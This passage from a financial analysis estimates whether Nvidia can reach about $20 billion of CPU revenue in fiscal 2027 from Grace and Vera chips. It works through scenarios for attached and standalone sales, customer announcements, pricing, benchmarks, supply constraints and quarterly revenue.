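Even the highest row is less than $1 billion, so Vera Rubin's very fast start contributed little to the CPU target, at least at $5,000 per chip. The Grace CPUs in Blackwell systems probably earned more in the same quarter, because $5 billion a year averages $1.25 billion a quarter.

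### Attached revenue in fiscal 2027

Sales of Grace and Vera are best estimated separately. For Grace, the $5 billion figure is a better starting point than any rack count, because an error in the count largely cancels out: a lower chip count implies a higher average price, and the revenue stays the same.

Nvidia's total revenue over those 12 months was about $303 billion. In fiscal 2027 it should be about $424 billion. If Vera Rubin brings in $60 billion of that, the remaining $364 billion would be 20% more than the earlier total. Grace's revenue would reach $6 billion if it grew at the same rate. The Morgan Stanley and DIGITIMES rack estimates imply growth of 14% to 19%, which gives nearly the same result.

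The main unknown for Vera is Rubin revenue in the fourth quarter. The low case assumes $20 billion, the same as in the third quarter. *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth* (Lee and Li, 2026) describes Vera Rubin as supply-constrained in the fourth quarter, so the low case is possible, though pessimistic. The middle case assumes $40 billion, and the high case assumes $60 billion, about half of Nvidia's expected data center revenue.

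The low case also assumes that Grace brings in no more revenue than it did in the 12 months to July. The high case uses McCarron's figure of 4 million CPUs and counts $2,300 of revenue for each Grace. The middle case assumes that Nvidia receives $6 million per Rubin rack, about halfway between the value of the rack's chips and the full rack price.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace revenue | $5.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $7.6 billion |
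| Vera Rubin revenue for the year | $40 billion | $60 billion | $80 billion |
| Nvidia's revenue per Rubin rack | $7.8 million | $6.0 million | $4.14 million |
| Attached Veras | 185,000 | 360,000 | 700,000 |
| Revenue from them at $5,000 each | $0.9 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.5 billion |
| **Total attached CPU revenue** | **$5.9 billion** | **$7.8 billion** | **$11.1 billion** |
| **Standalone revenue needed to reach $20 billion** | **$14.1 billion** | **$12.2 billion** | **$8.9 billion** |

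The high case is generous because it combines a CPU count near the upper limit set by Nvidia's revenue with the lowest plausible revenue per Rubin rack, which gives the most Vera CPUs. Even so, Nvidia would need almost $9 billion from standalone CPUs to reach its $20 billion target.

Nvidia could change these results by attributing more revenue to each Vera CPU. It is unlikely to have raised the price customers pay this year, because Kress said in November that the company was honoring the prices in existing orders. But it could attribute more of the system price to the CPU, or count the memory as part of the CPU. At Bernstein's prices, a Vera with its memory would be worth about $27,000. Attached revenue in the middle case would then be nearly $16 billion, and Nvidia would need only about $4 billion in standalone sales to reach its $20 billion target.

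Grace's revenue is evidence against this, since it doesn't seem to include memory. In the middle case, Nvidia would have to credit about $39,000 to each Vera, roughly 70% of the estimated price of a Rubin GPU, for attached CPUs alone to reach $20 billion.

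## Estimating sales of standalone Vera CPUs

If attached CPUs bring in $7.8 billion, as in the middle case, Nvidia needs about $12.2 billion from standalone CPUs to reach $20 billion. Almost all of that has to come from Vera, because the attached estimate already includes the Graces that Nvidia sells without GPUs.

Nvidia has named many customers for standalone Vera, but it hasn't said how many chips any of them is buying or at what price. There is much less evidence for these sales than for those of attached CPUs.

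### Who is buying

Announcements about Vera often don't make clear whether a company has bought the chip or only plans to use it. IT-Online's *Nvidia launches Vera CPU for agents* (2026), which reprints Nvidia's June announcement, first describes technology leaders as "planning to adopt" Vera, then lists them as customers "exploring" it, which involves no commitment to buy.

Kress was more specific on Nvidia's August call. She said standalone Veras were already shipping to Oracle's cloud business and SpaceX AI, and that shipments to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, would start in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She didn't say how many of the Veras that AWS is buying are standalone. The purchase orders she mentioned from every major hyperscaler were for Vera Rubin systems, whose CPUs count as attached.

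Oracle has gone furthest, making standalone Vera generally available on 28 October, according to *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* (Roach, 2026). Any Oracle cloud customer can now rent one. This doesn't bring Nvidia a new sale, because Nvidia normally records its revenue earlier, when Oracle takes delivery. The "multi-gigawatt" in the headline almost certainly describes Oracle's AI data centers as a whole, because a single gigawatt would power about two million Veras at 450 watts each, nearly the number of Grace CPUs Nvidia had shipped by May.

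After its January commitment, the cloud company CoreWeave announced on 30 September that it would add Vera to its cloud, and showed a rack already installed (CoreWeave, 2026).

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, said in July that it would run its agents on Vera (Constantin, 2026, *Perplexity signs up for Nvidia's Vera CPU*). If Perplexity rents the chips from a cloud company, Nvidia will already have counted them in its sale to that company, so adding up every named user would overstate sales.

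Meta is a large customer for Nvidia's CPUs but probably won't buy many Vera CPUs this year. In February 2026 the two companies announced the first large deployment of Grace without GPUs. They mentioned large-scale use of Vera only as a possibility for 2027.

| Customer | Furthest stage disclosed for standalone Vera | When | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Generally available to cloud customers | October | Not disclosed |
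| CoreWeave | Rack installed, cloud service announced | September | 128 CPUs per rack, number of racks not disclosed |
| SpaceX AI | Shipments under way | August | Not disclosed |
| AWS | Shipments due to start by 25 October | August | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | First systems received | May | Not disclosed |
| Perplexity | Plans to use it | July | Not disclosed |
| Nebius, Lambda, Nscale, ByteDance and the New York Stock Exchange | "Exploring" | June | None |
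| Meta | Possible large-scale use in 2027 | February | None |

The only quantity reported for a single customer is small. The news summary *Nvidia to Deliver Vera CPU in China by August* reports that a large Chinese cloud company was evaluating more than 300 servers with two Veras each. That is about 600 chips, worth roughly $12 million at the price quoted in the summary.

The named buyers include some of the world's largest purchasers of computing equipment, and several have taken delivery. Any of them could buy hundreds of thousands of CPUs, but nothing they have announced shows that they are buying that many this year.

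### Servers and racks

Operators of ordinary data centers can buy Vera in air-cooled servers with two processors. For companies that run agents or reinforcement learning on a very large scale, Nvidia offers the liquid-cooled rack of 256 processors. Customers can set each Vera to use between 250 and 450 watts, so the processors in a full rack can draw up to 115 kilowatts.

CoreWeave's version of the rack has 128 CPUs and 11,264 cores, half as many as Nvidia's full rack, so a report that a customer has bought "100 racks" could mean 12,800 CPUs or 25,600.

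Even the full rack doesn't hold an unusual number of cores. heise online's *Nvidia attacks AMD and Intel with ARM server processor Vera* points out that AMD and Intel systems can fit more. Supermicro, for example, sells a design that fits four processors into one rack unit, which is about 4.4 centimeters high. If each were a 192-core EPYC, about 30 rack units would match Nvidia's 22,528 cores. A standard rack has more than 40, though the customer would still have to power and cool all the processors.

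On 16 November, Nvidia (2026) announced a third rack design, for scientific computing. It has 192 Veras, about 300 TB of memory and the InfiniBand networking common in supercomputers. DKRZ, the German climate computing center, has chosen Vera for its next machine. The new racks ship from early 2027, and Nvidia's fiscal 2027 ends on 31 January, so they will add little to that year's sales.

### What a standalone Vera costs

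The low price is the $5,000 that Morgan Stanley and Bernstein estimated, excluding memory, for a Vera sold inside an NVL72 rack rather than on its own. The high price, from the Chinese news summary, is more than $20,000 before discounts for a single Vera and roughly $10 million for a 256-CPU rack.

| What the buyer gets | Price | Is memory included? |
|---|---|---|
| Vera in an NVL72 rack | $5,000 | No |
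| The same Vera with its 1.5 TB of memory | About $27,000 | Yes |
| Standalone Vera in China | More than $20,000 | Not stated, probably not |
| Server with two Veras | About $78,000 (calculated from the rack price) | Probably |
| Rack of 256 Veras in China | About $10 million, or $39,000 per CPU | Probably |

The rack price suggests that the $20,000 covers the chip but not its memory. At $20,000 each, 256 chips cost $5.1 million, which leaves $4.9 million for the rest of the rack. Nvidia recommends 200 TB of memory, which would cost about $2.9 million at Bernstein's June prices. The remaining $2 million is a plausible amount for networking, cooling, power supplies and assembly.

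If the $20,000 included memory, those other parts would have to cost $4.9 million. In Morgan Stanley's breakdown, an NVL72 rack has only about $2.6 million of parts besides its processors and the memory that a hyperscaler could buy itself, and a CPU rack should need less. So the $20,000 probably covers only the processor. But both prices are round numbers from one secondhand account, and large buyers elsewhere may get big discounts.

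Every Vera price is harder to interpret because memory costs have risen so fast. Bernstein's June estimate for a full 1.5 TB of memory was nearly double what the older price implied. In August, Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices were heading even higher next year.

When Intel or AMD sells a server CPU, the customer buys the memory from someone else, so the chip company's revenue excludes it. Nvidia can sell Vera with its memory. Suppose it charges $20,000 for the chip and passes on 0.8 TB of memory at a cost of $11,500. If it counts the whole $31,500 as CPU revenue, more than a third of its standalone CPU sales are memory, and $12.2 billion of those sales would include only about $7.7 billion of processors. Grace's revenue suggests that Nvidia leaves memory out, but most Graces were attached to GPUs, and the company could treat standalone Veras differently.

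A high standalone price could also raise attached revenue, if Nvidia divides the price of a Rubin system in proportion to standalone prices. If the CPU sells for $20,000 alone, each of the two GPUs for $55,000, and the set for $115,000, Nvidia would credit about $17,700 to each attached Vera instead of $5,000. In the middle case, that would move $4.6 billion from GPU to CPU revenue without any customer paying more, and reduce the required standalone revenue to about $7.6 billion.

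### How many Veras Nvidia has to sell

The next table uses prices of $5,000 and $20,000 per CPU, excluding memory. The rack columns show how many full racks of 256 the CPUs would fill, although many will go into ordinary servers.

| Standalone revenue | CPUs at $5,000 | Racks | CPUs at $20,000 | Racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1 million | 3,900 | 250,000 | 980 |
| $10 billion | 2 million | 7,800 | 500,000 | 1,950 |
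| $15 billion | 3 million | 11,700 | 750,000 | 2,930 |

At $5,000 each, Nvidia would need to sell 2.4 million standalone Veras to earn $12.2 billion. That is about as many as all the Grace chips it had shipped by May 2026, and almost seven times the 360,000 Veras estimated for Rubin systems in the middle case. Nothing known about the buyers suggests they would buy that many in the first year.

Nvidia would need to sell 610,000 standalone Vera CPUs at $20,000 each. That is about 3% of the server processors Intel and AMD shipped in 2025, so the market is easily large enough. But Nvidia would have to sell 1.7 standalone Veras for every one it sells with Rubin, its most important product.

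A more cautious assumption is that Nvidia sells as many Veras alone as with Rubin. At $20,000 each, 360,000 standalone Veras would bring in $7.2 billion and take total CPU revenue to about $15 billion. At $15,000, after a 25% discount, they would bring in $5.4 billion. The one-to-one ratio is only a guess, but the result fits Huang's "multi-billion dollar" forecast in March and allows for a good deal of growth since.

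Nvidia's November results provide a weak check on the $12.2 billion figure. The company shipped few standalone Veras before August, so reaching that figure would take about $6 billion in sales in each of the last two quarters. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia gave a third-quarter revenue figure for Rubin but said only that standalone Vera was in strong demand. Nvidia would probably have announced standalone Vera sales if they had reached $6 billion that quarter.

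### Why a customer might choose Vera

Nvidia's best argument is that a faster CPU gets more work out of expensive GPUs. Suppose one round of an agent's work takes 100 seconds, with the model running on GPUs for 80 seconds and tools running on a CPU for 20. A CPU that is 1.8 times as fast cuts the 20 seconds to 11 and the whole round to 91, so the agent completes about 10% more rounds in the same time. Nvidia cites the principle behind this, Amdahl's law, under which a part's share of the total time limits how much speeding up that part can help.

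Getting 10 percent more work from a $7.8 million GPU rack would easily justify buying a better CPU. However, the real gain is often smaller, because a well-run data center gives the GPUs another agent's work while the first agent waits. The case for a faster CPU is stronger in reinforcement learning. Nvidia says that when a CPU finishes testing a model's attempt too late, the result can't influence the next training step, and the GPU work that produced the attempt is wasted.

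The speed claims themselves rest on quite different tests:

| Claim | What lies behind it |
|---|---|
| 50% faster than x86 | Nvidia's figure, apparently for each thread when the whole chip is busy |
| 1.8 times as fast at "agentic tasks" | Nvidia's figure, from a SPEC benchmark |
| Twice the performance per watt | Huang's remark at GTC in March, with no test named |
| Five times the bandwidth per watt | Nvidia's figure, which seems to count only the power used by the memory |
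| Sandboxes start more than three times as fast | CoreWeave's own test against an unnamed x86 CPU |
| 1.9 times the performance in scientific computing | Nvidia's own tests |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* explains that the 50% is a per-core figure. If each of Vera's 88 cores did 50% more work than a core in a 192-core EPYC, Vera would match 132 of the EPYC's cores, and the full EPYC would still do 45% more work in total. A customer waiting for one program to finish would prefer Vera, while a customer with thousands of small jobs might get more from the EPYC.

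SPEC is a respected set of standard programs, but it doesn't measure how fast an agent works. Nvidia is also inconsistent about how typical its result is. Kress said in August that Vera "completes agentic task, 1.8x faster", but Nvidia's page for the rack gives the same figure as a maximum, "up to" 80% faster.

Nvidia says Vera's memory provides up to twice the bandwidth of a traditional CPU's and uses less than 30 watts, compared with more than 100 for DDR5. Those figures would give Vera more than six times the bandwidth per watt. HotHardware's *Vera Performance Revealed* puts the power at 50 watts for 768 GB, which would still give it about four times as much. The memory therefore saves about 50 or 70 watts, depending on which figure is used, but that is a small part of what a server uses.

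#### Independent tests

Phoronix, a website that tests Linux hardware, published the first outside results in May. By the geometric mean of all its tests (an average that suits ratios), Vera was about 11% faster than AMD's 64-core EPYC 9575F and 55% faster than Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P. It was also about 63% faster than Grace and compiled the Linux kernel in a record 20 seconds.

Nvidia hosted those tests at its headquarters and limited them to the kinds of work it designed Vera for. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU*, Vera didn't win most of them outright. A few very large wins, including in the ClickHouse database and a set of Java programs, raised its average. Phoronix could not measure power use, so the tests provided no evidence about efficiency.

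Vera has 38% more cores than the EPYC 9575F but was only 11% faster, so the EPYC may well have done more work per core. This comparison is rough because some programs don't use every core. AMD built the 9575F with fewer, faster cores for the same purpose Huang described for Vera.

In May, scientific computing looked like a possible weakness for Vera, because x86 chips have traditionally done well at it. Phoronix tested scientific workloads in October on machines with two processors each. ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026) reports that the two Veras, with 176 cores in total, had the best overall result, ahead of a pair of EPYC 9575Fs with 128 cores and pairs of EPYC 9755s and Xeon 6980Ps, each pair with 256 cores.

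In this test, the two Veras averaged 842 watts, or 421 each, with a peak of 1,044 watts for the pair. AMD and Intel rate the 9755 and the 6980P at 500 watts each. If those chips drew that much power, Vera would have to be about 70% faster to deliver twice their performance per watt, so most of Nvidia's claimed efficiency advantage would have to come from speed rather than low power.

The broadest comparison is Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center*, published on 30 October. The site used a machine that Nvidia provided, but chose its own tests. It compared two Veras with two Xeon 6980Ps, two EPYC 9755s and two 192-core EPYC 9965s, and every system had 1.5 TB of memory.

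Vera was the fastest at running Python, the language of much of the software around AI models. It also had by far the most memory bandwidth, at about 14 GB per second per core, more than twice as much as AMD's densest chips. It often matched or beat the x86 processors in general server work, which surprised the reviewers. The x86 chips often won at front-end work, such as answering large numbers of web requests, where more cores help.

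These results make Vera a credible competitor to the best x86 chips that were widely available in October, but they don't support a general claim that Vera is 1.8 times as fast. Tom's Hardware notes that the industry has no standard test of a complete agent, including its model calls, tools and waiting time. Nobody outside the companies involved has therefore yet checked how well Vera runs complete agents, which is what matters most to Nvidia's customers.

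### What could hold sales back

Software is the oldest obstacle for Arm servers. Python code written by an agent will usually run on Vera, but the code may depend on a compiled library that exists only for x86. And a company that uses agents to improve its x86 software will want to test the result on x86 machines. Nvidia's answer is to help adapt the programs. It has optimized compilers and scientific libraries for Vera, and Nvidia is working with two makers of chip-design software, whose programs ran up to 1.5 times as fast on selected jobs. (Nvidia is also using Vera to design its own chips, which brings in no revenue.)

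Oracle, Vera's most advanced customer, is still buying x86 CPUs. It plans to add clusters of Rubin GPUs attached to servers with two Intel Xeon 6 processors, according to Roach. If Oracle sometimes prefers Xeons even with Nvidia's own GPUs, it will presumably prefer them for plenty of ordinary work too.

Nvidia makes only one Vera model, while Intel and AMD sell dozens of server processors, many for less than $3,000. Every Vera has 88 working cores. The chip is made with 91, so Nvidia can use chips with up to three faulty cores, but Tom's Hardware expects it to scrap any with more. AMD or Intel would sell such a chip as a cheaper model with fewer cores. Customers can lower Vera's power setting, but they can't buy a smaller, cheaper version. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data center computing business, said in March that Nvidia never meant to serve the whole market with a single model and was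 making Vera to help with the work AI agents create.

This excludes Nvidia from much of the market by units, but from a smaller share by revenue. At $20,000 per CPU, Nvidia needs fairly few customers who want an expensive processor, and AI companies are the most likely buyers.

Some of the biggest potential customers, including Google and Microsoft, design their own Arm CPUs. Neither Google nor Microsoft was on Nvidia's June list of companies exploring Vera, and the two cloud companies furthest along with it, Oracle and CoreWeave, have no comparable chips of their own. Kress nevertheless expects every major hyperscaler to deploy Vera. Her best evidence is that AWS is buying standalone Veras even though it has made its own Graviton CPUs for years.

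Agents may also need fewer CPUs than Nvidia's figure of one core for each environment suggests. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, told Tom's Hardware about an agent that helps someone plan a vacation over a month. It might be busy for an hour and then idle for days. A cloud company can let many such agents share a core, as long as they aren't all active at once. CoreWeave says training demand is similarly uneven, with thousands of environments needed for an hour and then almost none. Such uneven demand favors renting, so cloud companies will probably be the main buyers and will try to keep each chip busy.

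AMD's and Intel's newest chips could be a bigger problem. All the independent tests compared Vera with an older generation. AMD's Venice has up to 256 cores, and Intel is preparing a new Xeon called Diamond Rapids. AMD says its existing EPYCs deliver 2.37 times Vera's performance in agent workloads and that Venice will deliver more than 3.3 times, according to a headline in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC*.

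AMD estimated those numbers without testing a Vera. According to its notes, it multiplied a Grace system's results on six workloads by 1.63, Vera's average lead over Grace in Phoronix's May tests, and then compared whole racks limited to 100 kilowatts. Vera's improvement over Grace may be quite different on AMD's six workloads, particularly those that need a lot of memory bandwidth.

Most of AMD's advantage probably comes from having more cores. Its 192-core EPYC has 2.18 times as many as Vera, close to the claimed advantage of 2.37 times, and Venice has 2.9 times as many. Nvidia replies that, instead of cores per dollar, customers should compare tokens per dollar, which is the output of the whole system, including GPUs, relative to its cost. That is a fair way to judge a CPU that keeps GPUs busy, but it is less useful for a company running web servers or thousands of mostly idle sandboxes.

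Venice is unlikely to take many sales from Nvidia before the end of January. Neither AMD nor Intel can make enough server CPUs to meet demand, so customers who need processors this winter may buy whichever good one is available. The competition will matter more in fiscal 2028, when Nvidia expects its CPU revenue to more than double and AMD expects to have more Venice chips to sell.

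## Whether Nvidia can deliver enough CPUs by January 2027

Demand for Vera counts toward the $20 billion only if Nvidia delivers the chips before fiscal 2027 ends on 31 January. In the middle case, Nvidia would have to deliver about 360,000 Veras in Rubin systems and, assuming a price of $20,000 each, another 610,000 sold separately.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Nvidia says Vera is in full production |
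| May | First standalone systems reach customers |
| August | Production shipments of Vera Rubin begin, and standalone Veras are shipping to Oracle and SpaceX AI |
| Third quarter, to 25 October | Volume shipments of both begin |
| Start of December | Output of Vera Rubin passes 1,000 racks a month |
| 31 January 2027 | Fiscal 2027 ends |

The fourth row, from Nvidia's supply announcement of 17 November, implies that the systems delivered in May were a small early batch and that Nvidia has at most 27 weeks to ship nearly all of the year's Vera CPUs, including standalone ones.

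Rubin arrived roughly on schedule. Kress had said in August that it would make up about 20% of data center revenue in the third quarter, or about $20 billion on the guidance at the time. Rubin brought in nearly that much. Many of the systems shipped late in the quarter, according to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Earnings Report* (2026), so Nvidia was probably shipping them faster in October than its average for the quarter.

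MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* reports that Ian Buck gave a production rate of "more than" 1,000 racks a month at Nvidia's December conference in Washington. A thousand racks hold 36,000 Veras, so over the 14 weeks of the fourth quarter that rate yields about 3,200 racks and 116,000 Veras, roughly half of what the middle case assumes for that quarter. The real gap may be smaller, because 1,000 is a minimum and Nvidia may book revenue from chips before the racks are finished. The shortfall also matters little for the CPU target, since the missing 124,000 Veras would be worth only $0.6 billion at $5,000 each.

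Nvidia's newest Vera product, the Vera RTX PRO Server, will probably miss the January 2027 deadline. Dell, HPE and other system makers will sell it from the first half of 2027, UDN reports. The server combines two Vera CPUs with eight Blackwell GPUs, so it has one CPU for every four GPUs instead of the usual one for every two.

New US export rules could also delay some deliveries. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Says AI Demand Still Outstrips Supply Despite Export Controls* reports that customers must certify that they know who is allowed to use their data centers before Nvidia can ship to them, and that the company was still waiting for those certificates on 1 December. In November, Kress said she expected results to stay strong because demand far exceeded supply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. Nvidia can presumably find another buyer for a delayed order, but it has only eight weeks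 left to do so.

### What limits production

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, makes many copies of a processor at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Packaging then joins the separate pieces of silicon and mounts them on a substrate. The processor goes onto a board with its LPDDR5X memory, and the board goes into a server or rack. A shortage at any of these steps delays the whole product.

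Nvidia has not said which step in its supply chain is the most constrained. When Schneider asked Huang in August to rank the constraints, Huang declined and said that "our entire supply chain is challenged". The evidence about each step is indirect.

**Memory** prices have risen the most sharply. The 970,000 Veras in the middle case would need about a million terabytes of LPDDR5X, costing about $15 billion at Bernstein's June prices. But high prices don't necessarily mean that memory is unavailable, and Nvidia has signed very large contracts for it. Kress said in November that Nvidia had secured its memory and advanced packaging, according to ETV Bharat. Nvidia's supply deals help less when a server maker or cloud company buys the memory modules for its Veras itself.

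**Packaging** is harder to judge. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin racks and Vera CPUs use TSMC's 5nm and 3nm manufacturing processes and CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology, but doesn't say which of these each chip uses. If Vera needs CoWoS, it competes with Nvidia's GPUs for that capacity. Kress called packaging secured, but IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027* reports that on the same call she listed it with wafers and substrates as something Nvidia was working to expand. Both can be true if Nvidia has enough packaging for its current plan but wants to sell more than that.

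The shortage of substrates will take the longest to fix. Kinsus, a Taiwanese supplier, has agreed to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, too late to help by January, and Kinsus aims to have the additional capacity in the third quarter of 2028. Intel is short of substrates too, so Nvidia can't easily get more by switching substrate suppliers.

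Nvidia has disclosed least about **wafers**. An advanced wafer generally takes three months or more to process, and packaging, testing and assembly follow. By early autumn, TSMC must therefore have started most of the chips that Nvidia will sell in January, and an extra order placed now would arrive too late.

**Boards and racks** seem the least likely bottleneck. By Morgan Stanley's count, manufacturers were building about 6,500 Grace Blackwell racks a month in February, several times the current output of Vera Rubin. Tom's Hardware reports that hyperscalers got their first Vera Rubin systems running in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took.

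Wafers and substrates are therefore the most likely limits this winter. Nvidia doesn't expect the wider shortage to end soon. Huang said in May that he thought the company would be "supply constrained throughout the entire life of Vera Rubin". Kress said in August that supply would remain a bottleneck at least through the end of fiscal 2028, and on 1 December she said "We still need more".

### Why Nvidia might not sell more Veras alone

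Every Vera Nvidia sells alone is one it can't put in a Rubin system. The storage and security products Huang described also use Vera. How Nvidia should divide a limited supply depends on which part is scarce.

If Nvidia is short of Veras, it would do better to put each one in a Rubin system than to sell it on its own. At Morgan Stanley's prices, a Vera and the two Rubins that go with it bring in $115,000, of which only $5,000 counts as CPU revenue. A standalone Vera brings in about $20,000 before discounts. Moving one Vera from a Rubin system to a standalone server would therefore bring Nvidia $15,000 closer to its CPU target but reduce its total revenue by $95,000.

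A memory shortage leads to the same choice. The 36 CPUs in an NVL72 rack can hold 54 TB of LPDDR5X, so a rack of 256 standalone Veras with the recommended 200 TB uses as much memory as 3.7 NVL72 racks. The GPUs and CPUs in those 3.7 racks would be worth about $15 million to Nvidia, compared with about $5 million for the 256 Veras.

Selling Vera CPUs alone makes the most sense when Rubin GPUs are the scarcer part. Nvidia would then have CPUs with no GPUs to pair them with, and each one it sold would add revenue. This could happen if, for example, Nvidia couldn't get enough of the stacked high-speed memory that GPUs need and Vera doesn't.

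In November, Kress said that agents were creating demand for CPUs far above supply, IT Masters Mag reports, although she may have been describing the whole industry, including Intel and AMD. If she meant that Vera was in short supply, Nvidia has good reason to serve its Rubin customers first.

Nvidia won't necessarily reserve all its Veras for Rubin systems. AWS is taking Veras both with Rubin and alone, and Nvidia is unlikely to refuse part of an order from a customer that is also buying 2 million GPUs. Nvidia may also accept lower revenue this year to get standalone Vera established before AMD can supply Venice in large numbers. These are reasons to expect substantial standalone sales, but they don't justify expecting 610,000.

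### Supply commitments

Nvidia's supply commitments, which are its promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity, rose from $119 billion at the end of the first quarter to $279 billion at the end of the second and $390 billion at the end of the third. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that Nvidia has secured plenty of CPUs.

Nvidia's total commitments cover everything it sells, and the company doesn't give a separate figure for CPUs. It attributed both increases mainly to memory, much of which goes into GPUs. The commitments are in dollars, so higher memory prices can increase them even if the number of chips stays the same.

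Most of the money is for later years. The July figures come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, and the October figures from Tom's Hardware.

| Due in | Commitments on 26 July | Commitments on 25 October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion | −$23 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion | +$116 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion | +$4 billion |
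| Fiscal 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion | +$14 billion |
| **Total** | **$279 billion** | **$390 billion** | **+$111 billion** |

The amount for fiscal 2028 rose by more than the total. The amount due this year fell, as expected with three months left instead of six.

Even the $69 billion of purchases due by January is more than Nvidia can use for this year's sales. It expects a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of the products) of 71% to 72% in the fourth quarter, which implies product costs of about $37 billion on revenue of $130 billion. At least $32 billion of the purchases must therefore be for products it will sell later or for future capacity. That fits the forecast of 75% growth next year, but it is little help in estimating how many Veras will ship before this year ends.

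#### The $145 billion figure

In May, Kress said that Nvidia had increased its "total supply" to $145 billion, including inventory, purchase commitments and prepayments to suppliers. Almost all of it was purchase commitments ($119 billion) and inventory ($25.8 billion).

Comparing the $145 billion with the later $279 billion would therefore understate the growth. Commitments alone rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter. Adding July's inventory of $31.6 billion brings the broader measure to about $311 billion, not counting any prepayments.

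Inventory is closer than commitments to something Nvidia can deliver soon, and Nvidia said it built up stock before July to prepare for Vera Rubin. It didn't say how much of that was CPUs. Its third-quarter Form 10-Q, which could give more detail about inventory, was still late on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). (Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 22 November, ten days after he resigned, so Kress is no longer interim chief executive.)

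### CPU revenue by quarter

The only CPU revenue figure Nvidia has disclosed that helps estimate quarterly revenue is the $5 billion or more from Grace in the 12 months to July. The estimate here divides that amount among the quarters in proportion to data center revenue. Nvidia (2025) reported data center revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025, and the growth rate Kress gave in May implies about $62 billion for the next quarter. Adding the first two quarters of fiscal 2027 brings the 12-month total to about $278 billion, and $5 billion is roughly 1.8% of that.

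Applying the same percentage to data center revenue without Rubin gives Grace's revenue for the rest of fiscal 2027. The estimate for attached Veras uses the middle case, with $6 million of revenue per Rubin rack and $5,000 per CPU. The estimate for standalone Veras uses the more cautious assumption that Nvidia sells one, at $20,000, for every Vera it sells with Rubin.

| Billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Year | Disclosed or inferred |
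|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center revenue | 75.2 | 89.0 | 107.6 | 121 | 393 | First three quarters disclosed, fourth inferred from guidance |
| Rubin platform revenue | 0 | 0 | Nearly 20 | 40 | 60 | Third quarter disclosed, fourth assumed |
| Grace | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 6.0 | Inferred from the disclosed 12-month total |
| Attached Vera | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Inferred |
| Standalone Vera | 0 | Close to 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 | Assumed |
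| **Total CPU revenue** | **1.4** | **1.6** | **4.6** | **7.5** | **15.0** | **Inferred** |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The row for standalone Vera is by far the least reliable, because the one-to-one ratio is a guess. ETV Bharat names standalone Vera among the products that drove data center growth in the third quarter, which fits the $2.4 billion figure but would also fit half or twice that. The Grace row is much more reliable, although each of its figures could be several percent too low because "exceeding $5 billion" is not an exact amount.

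Half of the year's estimated CPU revenue falls in the fourth quarter. Nvidia had therefore earned only a small part of the $20 billion when Kress gave the figure in May, and still had most of it to earn when she spoke in November.

### What the fourth quarter must bring

By this tally, Nvidia had earned about $7.5 billion from CPUs by 25 October. It would need another $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter to reach $20 billion, compared with an estimated $4.6 billion in the third. Even with the extra week, weekly CPU revenue would have to rise to about two and a half times its third-quarter level, from about $350 million to about $890 million.

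Grace and attached Veras would supply only about $2.7 billion of the $12.5 billion. Standalone Veras would have to supply the other $9.8 billion, or 490,000 chips in 14 weeks at $20,000 each. That is twice as many as would go into Rubin systems over the same period in the middle case, and four times as many as would be needed for Buck's rate of 1,000 racks a month.

The requirement changes with the assumptions:

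| Assumption | CPU revenue in the first three quarters | Needed in the fourth quarter | Share of $130 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the tally | $7.5 billion | $12.5 billion | 9.6% |
| Standalone sales of only $1 billion by October | $6.1 billion | $13.9 billion | 10.7% |
| Standalone sales of $6 billion by October | $11.1 billion | $8.9 billion | 6.8% |
| Nvidia credits $17,700 to each attached Vera | $9.1 billion | $10.9 billion | 8.4% |

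In the tally, CPUs made up about 4% of Nvidia's third-quarter revenue, so their share would have to more than double in the fourth quarter. If standalone sales had already reached $6 billion by October, the third-quarter share would have been about 7%, and Nvidia would only have to keep it at roughly that level.

The last row comes closest to the target without any more chips. If Nvidia divides the price of a Rubin system in proportion to standalone prices, it records far more revenue for attached Veras, and standalone sales need to bring in only $5.2 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with the $4.8 billion the tally already assumes. With $4.8 billion, total CPU revenue for the year would be about $19.6 billion, which one could fairly call "nearly $20 billion". This total depends on customers paying the full $20,000 for standalone Veras, and on Nvidia selling as many Veras alone as with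 Rubin.

Nvidia's revenue guidance neither confirms nor rules out $12.5 billion in fourth-quarter CPU revenue. Total revenue should rise by about $14 billion from the third quarter to the fourth, and CPUs would have to account for $7.9 billion of that. If Rubin revenue also doubled to $40 billion, Nvidia's other revenue would have to fall by about 14% for the total to stay at $130 billion. Some decline is likely as customers move from Blackwell to Rubin, but 14% would be steep for a quarter with an extra week.

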